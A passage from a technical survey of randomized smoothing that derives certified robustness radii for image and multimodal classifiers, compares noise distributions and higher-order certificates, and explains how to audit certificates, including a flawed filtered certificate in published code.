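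A perturbation's Euclidean length is never greater than its ℓ1 length, so a certified Euclidean radius R also holds for ℓ1. The ℓ1 radius cannot be larger than R, because the two lengths are equal when the adversary changes a single pixel value.

Converting a certified Euclidean radius R to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, because changing all d values by the same amount produces a Euclidean length √d times that amount. In 3,072 dimensions, a Euclidean radius of 1 allows a change of 1/55.4 = 0.018 per value, or about 4.6/255. The radius of 0.64 in the running example allows 2.9/255. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74, and the consistency-trained network described earlier had a certified accuracy of 21.0% at about that distance. Certifying 8/255 on a 224 × 224 photograph requires a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 votes, reaching that radius takes a noise level of at least 3.2,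 more than three times the highest level in the ImageNet results above.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally natural guarantees for other norms, and this turned out to be true for ℓ1.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

The worst region can be very different under uniform noise. If each pixel value gets independent noise spread evenly between −b and b, the noisy copies fill a cube around x. An adversary who raises one pixel value by t moves the cube by t. The likelihood ratio then takes only three values: 0 in the slab the cube leaves, 1 where the old and new cubes overlap, and infinity in the slab the cube enters.

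The worst-case classifier returns A throughout the slab left behind, which holds a share t/(2b) of the original votes and none of the shifted ones. It takes the rest of A's votes from the overlap. Every point there has the same ratio, so any part of the overlap of the right size will do, whether it is a block, a checkerboard or scattered dust. The worst region can have almost any shape, and the vote for A falls by exactly the share in the slab:

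lowest possible vote = p − t/(2b).

Setting this to one half gives t = 2b(p − ½). When the adversary spreads the change over several pixels, the share of the original cube outside the overlap is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2b), so the same radius holds for all ℓ1 perturbations. With σ = 0.5, b is 0.87, and a 90% vote certifies a radius of 0.69, slightly more than the 0.64 from Gaussian noise.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* proves a formula for a whole family of independent noises, including Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise (whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero). The ℓ1 radius is the value that the noise in a single pixel stays below with probability p_A. At equal standard deviation σ, the radii in multiples of σ are:

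| Noise | p_A = 0.7 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.52 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | 0.36 | 1.14 | 2.77 |
| Uniform | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.70 |

Uniform noise cannot certify a radius above 1.73σ, because once t reaches b the adversary can change half the votes. But it gives the largest radius when the top class's share of the votes is modest, as it usually is under strong noise. This probably explains why uniform noise did better in the experiments. At an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, networks trained and certified with uniform noise had certified accuracies of 42% on ImageNet and 43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% and 16% for Laplace noise.

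The paper also derives the best noise shape for each norm, at least for images whose vote is barely above one half. This shape is a Wulff crystal, which physicists use to describe how crystals minimise surface energy. For ℓ1 it is a cube, as in uniform noise, and for ℓ2 it is a ball. For ℓ∞ it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three, but in thousands of dimensions it is a polytope that is very hard to sample from. Round noise approximates this polytope well, and it did better than cube-shaped noise for ℓ∞ in the experiments. None of the round distributions tested beat the Gaussian for ℓ2.

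In *UniCR*, Hong, Wang and Hong (2022) search numerically for the radius when the noise has no known formula for it. They pick a direction, find how far the adversary can go in it before A could lose, and then vary the direction to look for the shortest such distance. Their results closely match the known formulas. But if the search misses the most dangerous direction, the radius it finds is too large, so for new kinds of noise the result is an approximation and not a proof.

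### Why other noise does not help against changes to every pixel

For ℓ∞, several groups proved in 2020 that changing the noise cannot remove the factor √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and returns A if the sum is below a threshold. An adversary who raises every value by η raises the sum by ηd. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent noise in different pixels partly cancels. The shift is therefore η√d/σ standard deviations, whatever the distribution of the noise in each pixel. With thousands of pixels the sum is approximately Gaussian, so other noise has much the same limits as Gaussian noise.

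Their theorem covers noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric around zero, continuous, and of standard deviation σ. If p_A is at least one half, no ℓ∞ radius above

σ/(2√(2d)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

can hold for all classifiers with these votes. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and votes of 90% and 10%, the limit is 5.1/255. Gaussian noise already certifies 2.9/255, so the best conceivable noise of this kind could not even double it. For other norms with exponent q above 2, where ℓ∞ is the extreme case, the √d becomes d^(1/2 − 1/q). Uniform noise, the best choice for ℓ1, does far worse here. Its ℓ∞ radius is less than 2√3σ/d even with unanimous votes, which is 0.14/255 in the same example.

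Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They consider noise that protects every base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size whenever the top class leads by more than a given margin. They prove that the variance of such noise must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Since pixel values have a limited range, the noise eventually obscures the image. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost optimal.

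*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* lets the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from one input to the next, but assumes that smoothing keeps some information. For any two pictures at distance 1 or more, some base classifier's votes on them must differ by a fixed amount. When the vote is a small fixed margin above one half, the certified ℓ∞ radius is then at most a constant divided by √d. The same theorem shows that ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d either. Súkeník and colleagues also cite Hayes's *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (2020) for the same difficulty with high dimensions.

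These theorems establish how the limit depends on d, but some of their constants are loose. For a change of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 photograph and a vote of 90% to 10%, the bound of Blum and colleagues requires an average noise level of at least 0.24, while Gaussian noise would need 9.5. At realistic image sizes, their theorem alone doesn't rule out a much better distribution whose noise is correlated across pixels.

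The noise level can also grow with the resolution. By the averaging argument in the previous section, a picture with twice as many pixels per side tolerates twice the noise. Both R and √d then double, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* excludes this through its assumption about information, which it calls very mild. But two pictures are at ℓ∞ distance 1 if a single pixel value differs by the full range, and a classifier of photographs doesn't need to tell such pictures apart. The theorems rule out only a certificate that stays useful in high dimensions at a fixed noise level.

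These limits also apply only to certificates based on the vote probabilities at x alone. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove that these probabilities and their derivatives of every order at x determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, so the limits do not carry over to certificates that use more than these probabilities.

A related bound limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) radius to roughly 5σ for Gaussian noise at any resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which despite its title describes a different method from that of Sun and colleagues, quotes a 2021 result for symmetric noise. Under that result, the radius is less than 5/√d times the length that the noise stays below with probability about p_A. For Gaussian noise that length is close to σ√d, so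 the factors of √d cancel.

### Text and images together

Some classifiers take inputs that no single norm describes. For example, a safety filter may read a picture and its caption, and an adversary can change both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, from May 2026, certifies such filters by adding Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly replacing some of the caption's tokens (words or word fragments).

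The two kinds of noise are independent, so the likelihood ratio of a noisy input is the ratio for its text multiplied by the ratio for its image. Two separate certificates are not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose the noisy text has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the original text and 0.4 and 0.6 under the attacked text, which gives ratios of 0.5 and 3. The image noise has σ = 0.5, the adversary can shift the image by 0.5, and "unsafe" gets 90% of the vote before the attack.

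- If the adversary changes only the text, "unsafe" keeps at least 70%.
- If the adversary changes only the image, it keeps at least 61%.
- If the adversary changes both, it can fall to 47%.

Each separate certificate would guarantee a majority, but the combined attack can still remove it. In the worst case, the region for "unsafe" is a different half-space for each text outcome. It extends to 1.01 in front of the image when the text has the low ratio, but only to 0.11 when the text has the high ratio. Applying first the text bound and then the image bound gives a valid but lower limit of 32%.

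In general, for each allowed change to the text, a computer finds the threshold on the combined ratio at which the region's probability equals the measured vote, then calculates the region's probability after the attack. The smallest result across all changes is the guaranteed vote. For the random word replacement used here, every attack that adds the same number of tokens gives the same result, so only one attack needs to be checked for each number of added tokens.

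The researchers tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and image as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 memes in which the text and the image were each safe alone but unsafe together. The adversary could append tokens to the text and change the image. On the 100 memes where at least one method could certify something, the averages were:

| Method | Certified image radius | Certified number of appended tokens |
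|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

Protection against changes to both image and text is only slightly weaker than protection against one alone. It weakens quickly as the adversary adds more tokens, and almost nothing could be certified for additions of five or more. If the adversary may replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified change falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 156 for image noise alone.

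These radii depend heavily on the threshold. The filter counts an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) get that label. By the threshold formula, an image with only half its votes for "unsafe" has a certified radius of 3.91 at σ = 1, so nearly all of the 3.99 comes from the low threshold rather than the strength of the vote. In attacks within the certified limits, the share of "safe" answers averaged about 74%. This doesn't violate the certificate, but a majority-vote filter would have let those memes through.

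The same threshold is hard to apply to harmless inputs. The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.01. Even if none of the copies is labeled "unsafe", the upper bound on the probability of that label is 0.046%, ten times the threshold. Confirming that a harmless meme is below the threshold takes about 100,000 copies with no "unsafe" labels.

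## Getting past the half-space bound with more information

The vote probabilities at x alone cannot justify a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), because a classifier with a flat boundary has the same probabilities and fails just beyond that radius. The classifier in use, f, may be very different. Measuring something else about f can rule out the flat boundary, and perhaps many other bad cases, and so certify a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier.

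### How far the certificate can fall short

Suppose the input has one coordinate, σ = 1, and f returns B between −t and t and A everywhere else. The noisy input is most likely to land in that interval when x = 0, so B's share of the vote is highest there. If t is below 0.674, even that share is less than half, so g returns A at every input and no perturbation of any size can change its answer.

The certificate at x = 0 depends only on A's share of the vote, which is 2Φ(−t). For t = 0.668 this is 50.4%, and the certified radius is 0.01. Moving t closer to 0.674 makes the certified radius as small as we like, while the true radius stays infinite. The certificate must hold even if all of B's votes lie on one side of x, in which case a small shift toward them would give B the majority.

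In many dimensions the gap can be large even for a confident classifier. Suppose A's decision region is a ball centred on x that holds 90% of the noise cloud, with σ = 0.5 as in the running example. The certified radius is 0.64 in every dimension, but the distance at which A really loses its majority is much longer:

| Number of pixel values | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
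| 100 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.64 | 5.0 |
| 150,528 (full-size photograph) | 0.64 | 13.3 |

A noisy copy falls outside the ball when its noise is too long. In many dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to δ, so by Pythagoras' theorem the shift adds about ‖δ‖² to the noise's squared length. Before the shift, that squared length has mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d), so the squared radius of a ball holding 90% of the cloud exceeds the mean by about 1.28σ²√(2d). The true radius is roughly the square root of this excess, so it grows as the fourth root of d.

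### Several quotas at once

In the earlier four-cell example, A had 70% of the original probability, and the worst region was cells 1 and 2, which had only 34% of the probability after the shift. Suppose we also test the classifier under a second kind of noise, and A gets 80% of the vote.

| Cell | Original noise | Second noise | Shifted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
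| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Cells 1 and 2 hold only 30% of the second noise, so they can no longer be A's region. The worst region that meets both quotas consists of cells 1, 3 and 4, which guarantees A 76% after the shift, up from 34% with only the first quota.

To find the worst region in general, we assign a weight to each quota and include a cell if the weighted sum of its contributions to the quotas exceeds its shifted probability. With a weight of 0.1 on the original probability and 1 on the second quantity, cell 1 has a weighted sum of 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. Its shifted probability is 0.10, so it goes into the region. Cell 2 stays out because its weighted sum is 0.23 and its shifted probability is 0.24. Cells 3 and 4 go in because their weighted sums exceed their shifted probabilities.

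Chernoff and Scheffé published the general rule in 1952. Let h(z) again be the probability that f returns A at z, and suppose we have measured n quantities of the form c_i = ∫ h·q_i, where each q_i is a known function. (For the ordinary vote, q_i is the density of the noise around x.) If there are prices λ₁, …, λ_n for which the region

S = all z where μ_Y(z) ≤ λ₁q₁(z) + … + λ_n q_n(z)

matches all n measurements, then no classifier that matches them has a lower vote for A under the shifted density μ_Y. With one measurement, dividing by μ_X turns the rule into the likelihood-ratio threshold used so far.

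The proof works as before. Let q be the noise density around the perturbed input and w the weighted sum of the functions whose integrals are the measurements, so that S contains the points where q ≤ w. Wherever another classifier differs from S, it either leaves out a point where q ≤ w or includes one where q > w. The integral of q − w over that classifier's region therefore cannot be lower than the integral over S. Both classifiers match the same measurements, so their integrals of w are equal, and the integral of q over S cannot be higher.

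The weights λ_i need not be exact. For any weights, A's vote after the shift is at least λ₁c₁ + … + λ_n c_n minus a correction. To compute the correction, take the weighted sum of what each input would add to the c_i if classified as A, and total the amounts by which these sums exceed the inputs' probability densities after the shift. In the example, the bound is 0.07 + 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.76. Poorly chosen weights only lower the guarantee. If the c_i are lower bounds instead of exact values, the formula still holds as long as no weight is negative.

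### The gradient of the vote

A vote of p can have a slope of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, and only a half-space reaches that slope. If the vote's gradient at x is smaller, A's region isn't a half-space and the radius certified by the half-space bound is too short. Mohapatra and colleagues derived the exact certificate for a known vote and a known gradient length G. Levine, Kumar and colleagues derived it independently in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

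The lemma gives the shape of the worst region. The gradient is E[h(x + ε)ε]/σ², where the average runs over all noisy copies and those that f does not label A count as zero. It therefore adds the function s·μ_X(z) to the measurements, where s is the distance from x in the direction of δ. After dividing by μ_X, a point belongs to the region if its likelihood ratio, an exponential function of s, is at most λ₁ + λ₂s. An exponential curve crosses a straight line at most twice, so the worst region is a slab between two parallel planes. With the planes at aσ and bσ, a and b follow from

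Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p and φ(b) − φ(a) = σG,

and the certified radius is the value of R at which Φ(b − R/σ) − Φ(a − R/σ) equals one half. (Mohapatra and colleagues print the gradient equation with the opposite sign, which makes the radius of a half-space come out negative.)

The gain is largest when the gradient is zero and the slab is centred on x. In multiples of σ, the radii are then:

| Vote for A | Vote alone | Vote and zero gradient |
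|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 |

In the running example, the certificate can rise from 0.64 to at most 0.82, and a gradient of half the maximum length gives 0.71. Levine and colleagues regard this limit as a fundamental negative result because the bound is exact. Two groups of errors on opposite sides of x, each holding half of the votes against A, are enough to make the gradient zero, so the errors need not surround x evenly. For the CIFAR-10-sized ball, whose gradient at x is zero, the certificate rises only to 0.82, although the true radius is 5.0. For the one-dimensional classifier, it rises from 0.01 to 0.14.

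### What it costs to measure the gradient

The obvious way to estimate the gradient is to multiply each noise vector by 1 if f returns A and by 0 otherwise, average the results and divide by σ². For a CIFAR-10 image with a 90% vote and 100,000 noisy copies, the random error in this estimate has a length of about 0.17/σ. The longest possible gradient at that vote is 0.18/σ, so the estimate would be nearly that long even if the true gradient were zero.

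Both groups avoid this by estimating the squared length from products of independent noise vectors, in which the random errors cancel on average. Levine and colleagues pair each noisy copy with one other, and the number of copies they need grows in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues average each half of the copies and multiply the two averages. This pairs every copy in one half with every copy in the other, and the number of copies they need grows only as √d.

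Levine and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and saw no significant gains below 10 million noisy copies. The same precision on a CIFAR-10 image would take about 600 million. With fewer copies, the certified radius can shrink, because the failure probability α is split between the estimates of the vote and the gradient.

Mohapatra and colleagues used 200,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, and their Euclidean radii improved only marginally. They gained much more for ℓ1 perturbations and for Euclidean perturbations of the red colour channel alone. With gradient information, the certified radius is shortest in the direction opposite to the gradient, where the vote falls fastest. An adversary who can change only one pixel or one colour usually cannot move in that direction. These certificates need only a few norms of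 the gradient. Estimating the whole vector would take 10 billion copies for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

### Testing opposite points

Levine and colleagues also propose a cheaper measurement, which they call dipole smoothing. For each noise vector ε they run f on both x + ε and x − ε. Let C_S be the probability that f returns A at both points, and C_N the probability that it returns A at x + ε but not at x − ε. The two add up to the ordinary vote. After a shift of length r, A keeps at least

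Φ(Φ⁻¹(C_N) − r/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C_S)/2) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C_S)/2) − r/σ).

If f errs at both x + ε and x − ε, shifting the cloud in one direction cannot move it towards both errors. In the worst case, A's region is a slab centred on x plus a separate piece far behind it. The formula gives the usual shift bound for a half-space. For the ball, every error has a mirror image, so C_N is zero and the radius is again 0.82.

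The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The drawbacks are that half as many noise vectors are independent and that two probabilities share α. On the ball, 100,000 runs of f still certify 0.81. On real CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the improvements were modest and mostly limited to pictures with short radii. They were clearer with a million runs than with 100,000. Where the radius was already long, the extra sampling error typically shortened it by less than 1%.

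Sampling error is therefore not the main obstacle for this method. The errors of real networks probably lie mostly on one side of the picture. As evidence, Ford and colleagues found that the average of many errors under noise was itself an error close to the picture. If so, a half-space describes the errors fairly well, and there is little room to improve on the ordinary certificate.

### A second noise distribution

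In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure A's vote under both the original noise and a second noise distribution Q. Only the original noise defines the smoothed classifier g, so an adversary cannot change what g returns by influencing the choice of Q. The user can therefore choose Q separately for each picture without the difficulties of input-dependent noise levels.

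One choice of Q is the original noise restricted to vectors no longer than some length T. Its density is proportional to the original density inside a ball of radius T and zero outside, so the worst region is defined by one threshold on the likelihood ratio inside the ball and another outside. With Gaussian noise, one plane bounds the worst region inside the ball, and a different, parallel plane bounds it outside.

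If A gets 100% of the vote under Q, the entire ball belongs to A. If all of A's original votes also come from inside the ball, we know A's region exactly and can certify the true radius, which is 5.0 instead of 0.64 for the CIFAR-10-sized ball. Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, one extra probability is enough to certify the true radius for a region of any shape, provided Q covers exactly the decision region of one class. But choosing such a Q requires knowing the region in advance.

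Their main theorem assumes less. The *concentration condition* requires f to make no errors within a ball around x that holds a fixed share of the Gaussian noise, for example half. For large enough d, they can then certify a radius of at least

0.02σ√d.

For a full-size photograph with σ = 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius of 0.02σ√d is 3.9. Dividing by √d to convert to ℓ∞ leaves 0.02σ at any resolution, so this certificate avoids the dimension limits on certificates that use only vote probabilities.

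The theorem doesn't hold for smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise. If f is right only inside the ball, the true radius grows as the fourth root of d, and no certificate can exceed it. Li and colleagues instead use a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k)·exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)),

with k slightly below d/2 and σ′ chosen so that the average squared length is still σ²d. This spreads the noise over a wide range of lengths instead of a thin shell. In their ImageNet experiments, the squared length has a standard deviation of half its average, compared with 0.4% for a Gaussian. Its median is 8% below the average, so most noisy copies are well inside a ball of radius σ√d. A shift can add 8% of σ²d to the squared length before the majority leaves, which allows a radius of about 0.29σ√d. The theorem's 0.02 is a cautious constant that covers a range of values of k.

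To test whether real networks meet the condition, the researchers applied random perturbations to 89 photographs that an ImageNet network classified correctly, trying 1,000 perturbations at each of a series of lengths. For most photographs, the network was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it. This supports an approximate version of the condition. The exact version allows no region of errors, however small, within a distance of about 194 from the photograph, but attacks find errors within a distance of 1.

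Computing the certificate takes a few seconds per picture, compared with about 200 seconds of sampling on ImageNet. A program searches for the two prices and for the least favourable pair of probabilities within the confidence intervals, which need not be the two lower ends. With 100,000 copies, divided equally between the two distributions, and networks trained for consistency, certified accuracy in per cent was:

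| Dataset | Certificate | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One distribution | 50.9 | 32.3 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two distributions | 52.5 | 35.2 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet | One distribution | 49.8 | 36.8 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | Two distributions | 52.4 | 39.3 | 22.6 | 10.4 |

These gains of one to four points include the sampling error, but both rows of each pair use the generalised noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise and the ordinary certificate, the same training method reached 57.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, as reported earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this standard combination matches or slightly outperforms theirs. They suggest training networks for the new certificate, because training on the generalised noise weakened the concentration the method relies on.

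### Many noise distributions

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) examines how much one could learn with any number of noise distributions. It analyses uniform noise in a ball around x and compares each certificate with the perfect one, which uses complete knowledge of f. For a cone-shaped decision region, the certificate from a single distribution falls further below the perfect one as the cone gets sharper and the dimension rises. In the extreme case, the lower bound it gives on the vote is zero, even though the classification task is trivial.

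When the adversary shifts the ball of noise, it no longer covers a crescent of the original ball, and the certificate has to allow for the possibility that A's votes came from that crescent. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the crescent contains almost all of the original ball's volume. Part of this effect comes from keeping the radius fixed as the dimension d grows, because the noise along any one direction then shrinks as 1/√d.

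The paper also proposes a test for real networks. Where the single-distribution certificate is exact, the vote for A must fall when the ball of noise grows slightly. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the measured vote rose for about 41% of the pictures. This is weak evidence of a gap, because even if the true vote didn't change, sampling error would make it appear to rise for up to half of the pictures. The test also doesn't measure how much a better certificate would increase the radius.

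By a theorem in the paper, finitely many noise distributions can bring the certificate as close to the perfect one as desired. The proof divides the space into small cubes, tests each one with a separate noise distribution, and keeps those that lie entirely in A's region. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. Even cutting each axis of the CIFAR-10 input space in two gives about 10⁹²⁵ cubes.

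Prior knowledge greatly reduces the number of noise distributions needed. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a known place, two uniform distributions with different radii determine its angle, which gives the perfect certificate. If the distance to the tip is unknown, the user first enlarges the ball of noise until errors appear. The paper expresses hope that a similar method will work for networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, but it has no such result. Li and colleagues face the same difficulty, because one well-chosen distribution is enough only for someone who already knows the region.

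### What a limited number of votes can establish

The sampling ceiling described earlier also applies to these certificates. Suppose f returns A on all 100,000 Gaussian copies of x. A classifier with a flat boundary 3.81σ from x would produce the same result with probability 0.001. No method that uses only these labels can therefore certify a radius larger than 3.81σ at α = 0.001, whether it computes a vote, a gradient, derivatives of every order or the agreement between opposite points.

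The largest theoretical gains therefore disappear. The true radius of the CIFAR-10-sized ball is about 10σ, and ruling out a flat boundary at that distance with Gaussian noise of level σ would take about 10²⁴ copies. Stronger noise would reach the boundary more often, but it would also put almost every copy outside the ball, where f no longer returns A.

For this ball, with σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote, the certificates compare as follows:

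| Information | Exact probabilities | 100,000 runs of f |
|---|---|---|
| Vote alone | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Opposite points | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Vote under a second, truncated noise | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The figures for the truncated noise assume that the user has guessed the ball's radius correctly. Even when the probabilities are estimated from samples, this noise nearly triples the certified radius, to 1.7. That figure hardly changes with dimension, though, while the radius for exact probabilities keeps growing. The generalised Gaussian's longer tails raise the ceiling only to about 4.8σ in the ImageNet setting. At σ = 0.5 that is 2.4, well below the 3.9 that the theorem gives for exact probabilities. Li and colleagues likewise found in simulations that sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth, although more samples still increase the radius.

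### A limit on the base classifier's own sensitivity

Information that doesn't come from votes can avoid the ceiling. For example, the base classifier can be designed to guarantee that its score for class A, which lies between 0 and 1, changes by at most L per unit of distance. Delattre and colleagues also use such a Lipschitz bound to improve the certificate in the 2025 paper that introduced class partitioning.

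With two classes and averaged scores, we can work out the exact bound directly. A half-space is no longer permitted, because its score would jump from 1 to 0 at the boundary. The steepest permitted drop is a ramp of width 1/L. Moving in the direction of δ, the ramp can cross any other permitted score with the same average at x only once, and it is higher before the crossing and lower after it. Shifting the input by δ gives more weight to points further in that direction, so the ramp's average falls the most.

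The smoothed score falls to one half when the noise cloud is centred on the middle of the ramp. The certified radius R is therefore the solution of

P(σZ + U ≤ R) = p,

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable and U is uniform between −1/(2L) and 1/(2L). The Lipschitz bound lengthens the radius as if extra noise of width 1/L had been present in the direction of the attack. For an average score of 0.9 at σ = 0.5, the radii are:

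| Largest change in score per unit of distance (L) | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

A small L also reduces the number of noisy copies needed. The variance of the score under noise is at most σ²L², by a standard inequality for Gaussian variables. At σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2 this bound is 0.01, compared with a variance of 0.09 for a 90% vote, so about a ninth as many copies give the same precision. However, a small L shrinks the margin between classes. At L = 0.2, the input must move a distance of at least 5 for the score to rise from 0 to 1, and many pictures may have scores close to one half. Researchers call this the Lipschitz–variance–margin trade-off.

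The gain is only available for networks with a small, proven L. Computing L exactly for an ordinary deep network is intractable, and the computable upper bounds are typically very large. At L = 10, the radius in the example is still 0.64. Levine and colleagues object that building a network with a small L defeats the purpose of randomised smoothing, which is to certify networks without restricting their design. The method also needs averaged scores, because if f returns only labels, its output jumps at every decision boundary and no finite L exists.

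## Checking a certificate: how it can be wrong or mean less than it seems

A certificate consists of a label and a radius. To check it, an auditor also needs the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the failure probability, the code that turned votes into a radius, and a description of the system that will run in practice. The checks below start with the proof, because the later checks are pointless if the proof contains a mistake.

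### Is the certified probability that of a fixed event?

The shift bound applies only to a fixed set of points, so the auditor should check which fraction the issuer used as p in σΦ⁻¹(p). Its denominator should include all noisy copies, not just those that passed a filter.

Suppose that in the running example a filter discards 90% of the noisy copies, and A gets 90% of the votes that remain. The usual formula would give a radius of 0.64. But only 9% of all copies are both kept and labelled A, and 1% are kept and labelled B. Khilji and colleagues prove that the general formula is valid for these joint probabilities:

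R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) = 0.25.

The points that are kept and labelled A form a fixed set, as do those kept and labelled B, so the shift bound limits how much the probability of each set can change. Dividing both probabilities by the share of copies kept does not change which is larger, so the radius holds for the filtered classifier exactly as it runs. The calculation needs no extra runs of the network.

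In the one-coordinate counterexample described earlier, only the tails below −1 and above 1 survive. Label 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, which gives a claimed radius of 0.19. The true distance is 0.10, because the noise is centred on −0.1 and the two labels tie when the centre reaches 0. Using the joint probabilities, 0.184 and 0.136, instead gives exactly 0.10.

No fixed correction to the share of surviving votes can make the certified radius valid. If the two tails start 3σ from the midpoint, an input whose label gets 90% of the surviving votes can be only 0.33σ from the boundary, while the formula gives 1.28σ. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share between 50% and 100%, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input. An auditor who doesn't know how many copies the filter discarded cannot check the certificate.

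The exception is a convex filter, such as one that keeps copies whose pixel values all lie within a certain range. A confidence filter usually isn't convex, because it keeps confident points on both sides of a decision boundary and discards the uncertain ones between them. When the centre moves a small distance, the average of the surviving values moves by that distance times the ratio of their variance to σ². A convex filter never increases the variance, so the average moves no further than the centre. With a filter that keeps only the two tails beyond ±1, the average moves about 2.5 times as far as the centre when the centre is near 0.

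Some filters that are not convex still keep the variance at or below σ² in every direction, wherever the centre is. Khilji and colleagues show that the 2018 formula based on Rényi divergence is valid for the votes that survive such a filter. They tested one on 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At radius 0.2, the formula certified the correct label for 44.6% of the pictures, and the joint probabilities did so for 36.3%. Without a filter, the figure was 47.4%.

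### An invalid certificate in released code

The same researchers found the error in the public code of AuditVotes, a 2026 defence by Lai and colleagues. AuditVotes is mainly for networks that classify graphs, but the error is in its extension to images. The code makes noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, with σ = 0.25, and discards every copy on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or less. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound using the number of copies kept instead of the number drawn, and puts the bound into the usual formula.

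Khilji and colleagues ran the released network with 10,000 votes per picture on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,021 newer pictures. The share of pictures with the correct label and a radius above 0.5 was:

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving votes in the usual formula (invalid) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Joint probabilities (valid) | 32.0% | 17.5% |
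| No filter (valid) | 39.2% | 24.0% |

The filter seemed to add 21 points on CIFAR-10 but actually subtracted 7. In a comparison of nine confidence thresholds on 1,000 of the pictures, using no filter worked best, and the other 9,000 pictures confirmed this. A network trained for use with a filter might still benefit from one.

A claimed radius can be correct even without a valid proof, so the researchers looked for actual label changes. They picked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images by a fixed rule that ignored the network's predictions, and 107 had a positive claimed radius. For each of these, they ran a gradient attack from four starting points and tested each resulting candidate on 50,000 fresh noisy copies. Twelve images had a candidate that seemed to change the label.

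The final test used 250,000 new copies of each original and each altered picture, with a combined failure probability of 0.001 for all its statistical statements. It confirmed all twelve label changes, which occurred at 86% to 99% of the claimed radius. In one case the original label led its rival by 88 percentage points of the surviving votes, which implies a claimed radius of at least 0.37, but a perturbation of length 0.32 put the rival 29 points ahead. Sampling error cannot explain twelve such cases, because the expected number of false certificates among 128 is about 0.1 at α = 0.001. The attack may have missed other cases.

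### Are the statistics sound?

The code should estimate A's probability from a fresh batch of noisy copies, not from the batch used to pick A. With the majority formula, using a single batch for both at most doubles the failure probability, because only a class whose true probability is close to one half has a real chance of being wrongly certified as the majority, and at most two classes can be that close. A single batch is sound if the code divides α among the classes and calculates a bound for each one before it picks A.

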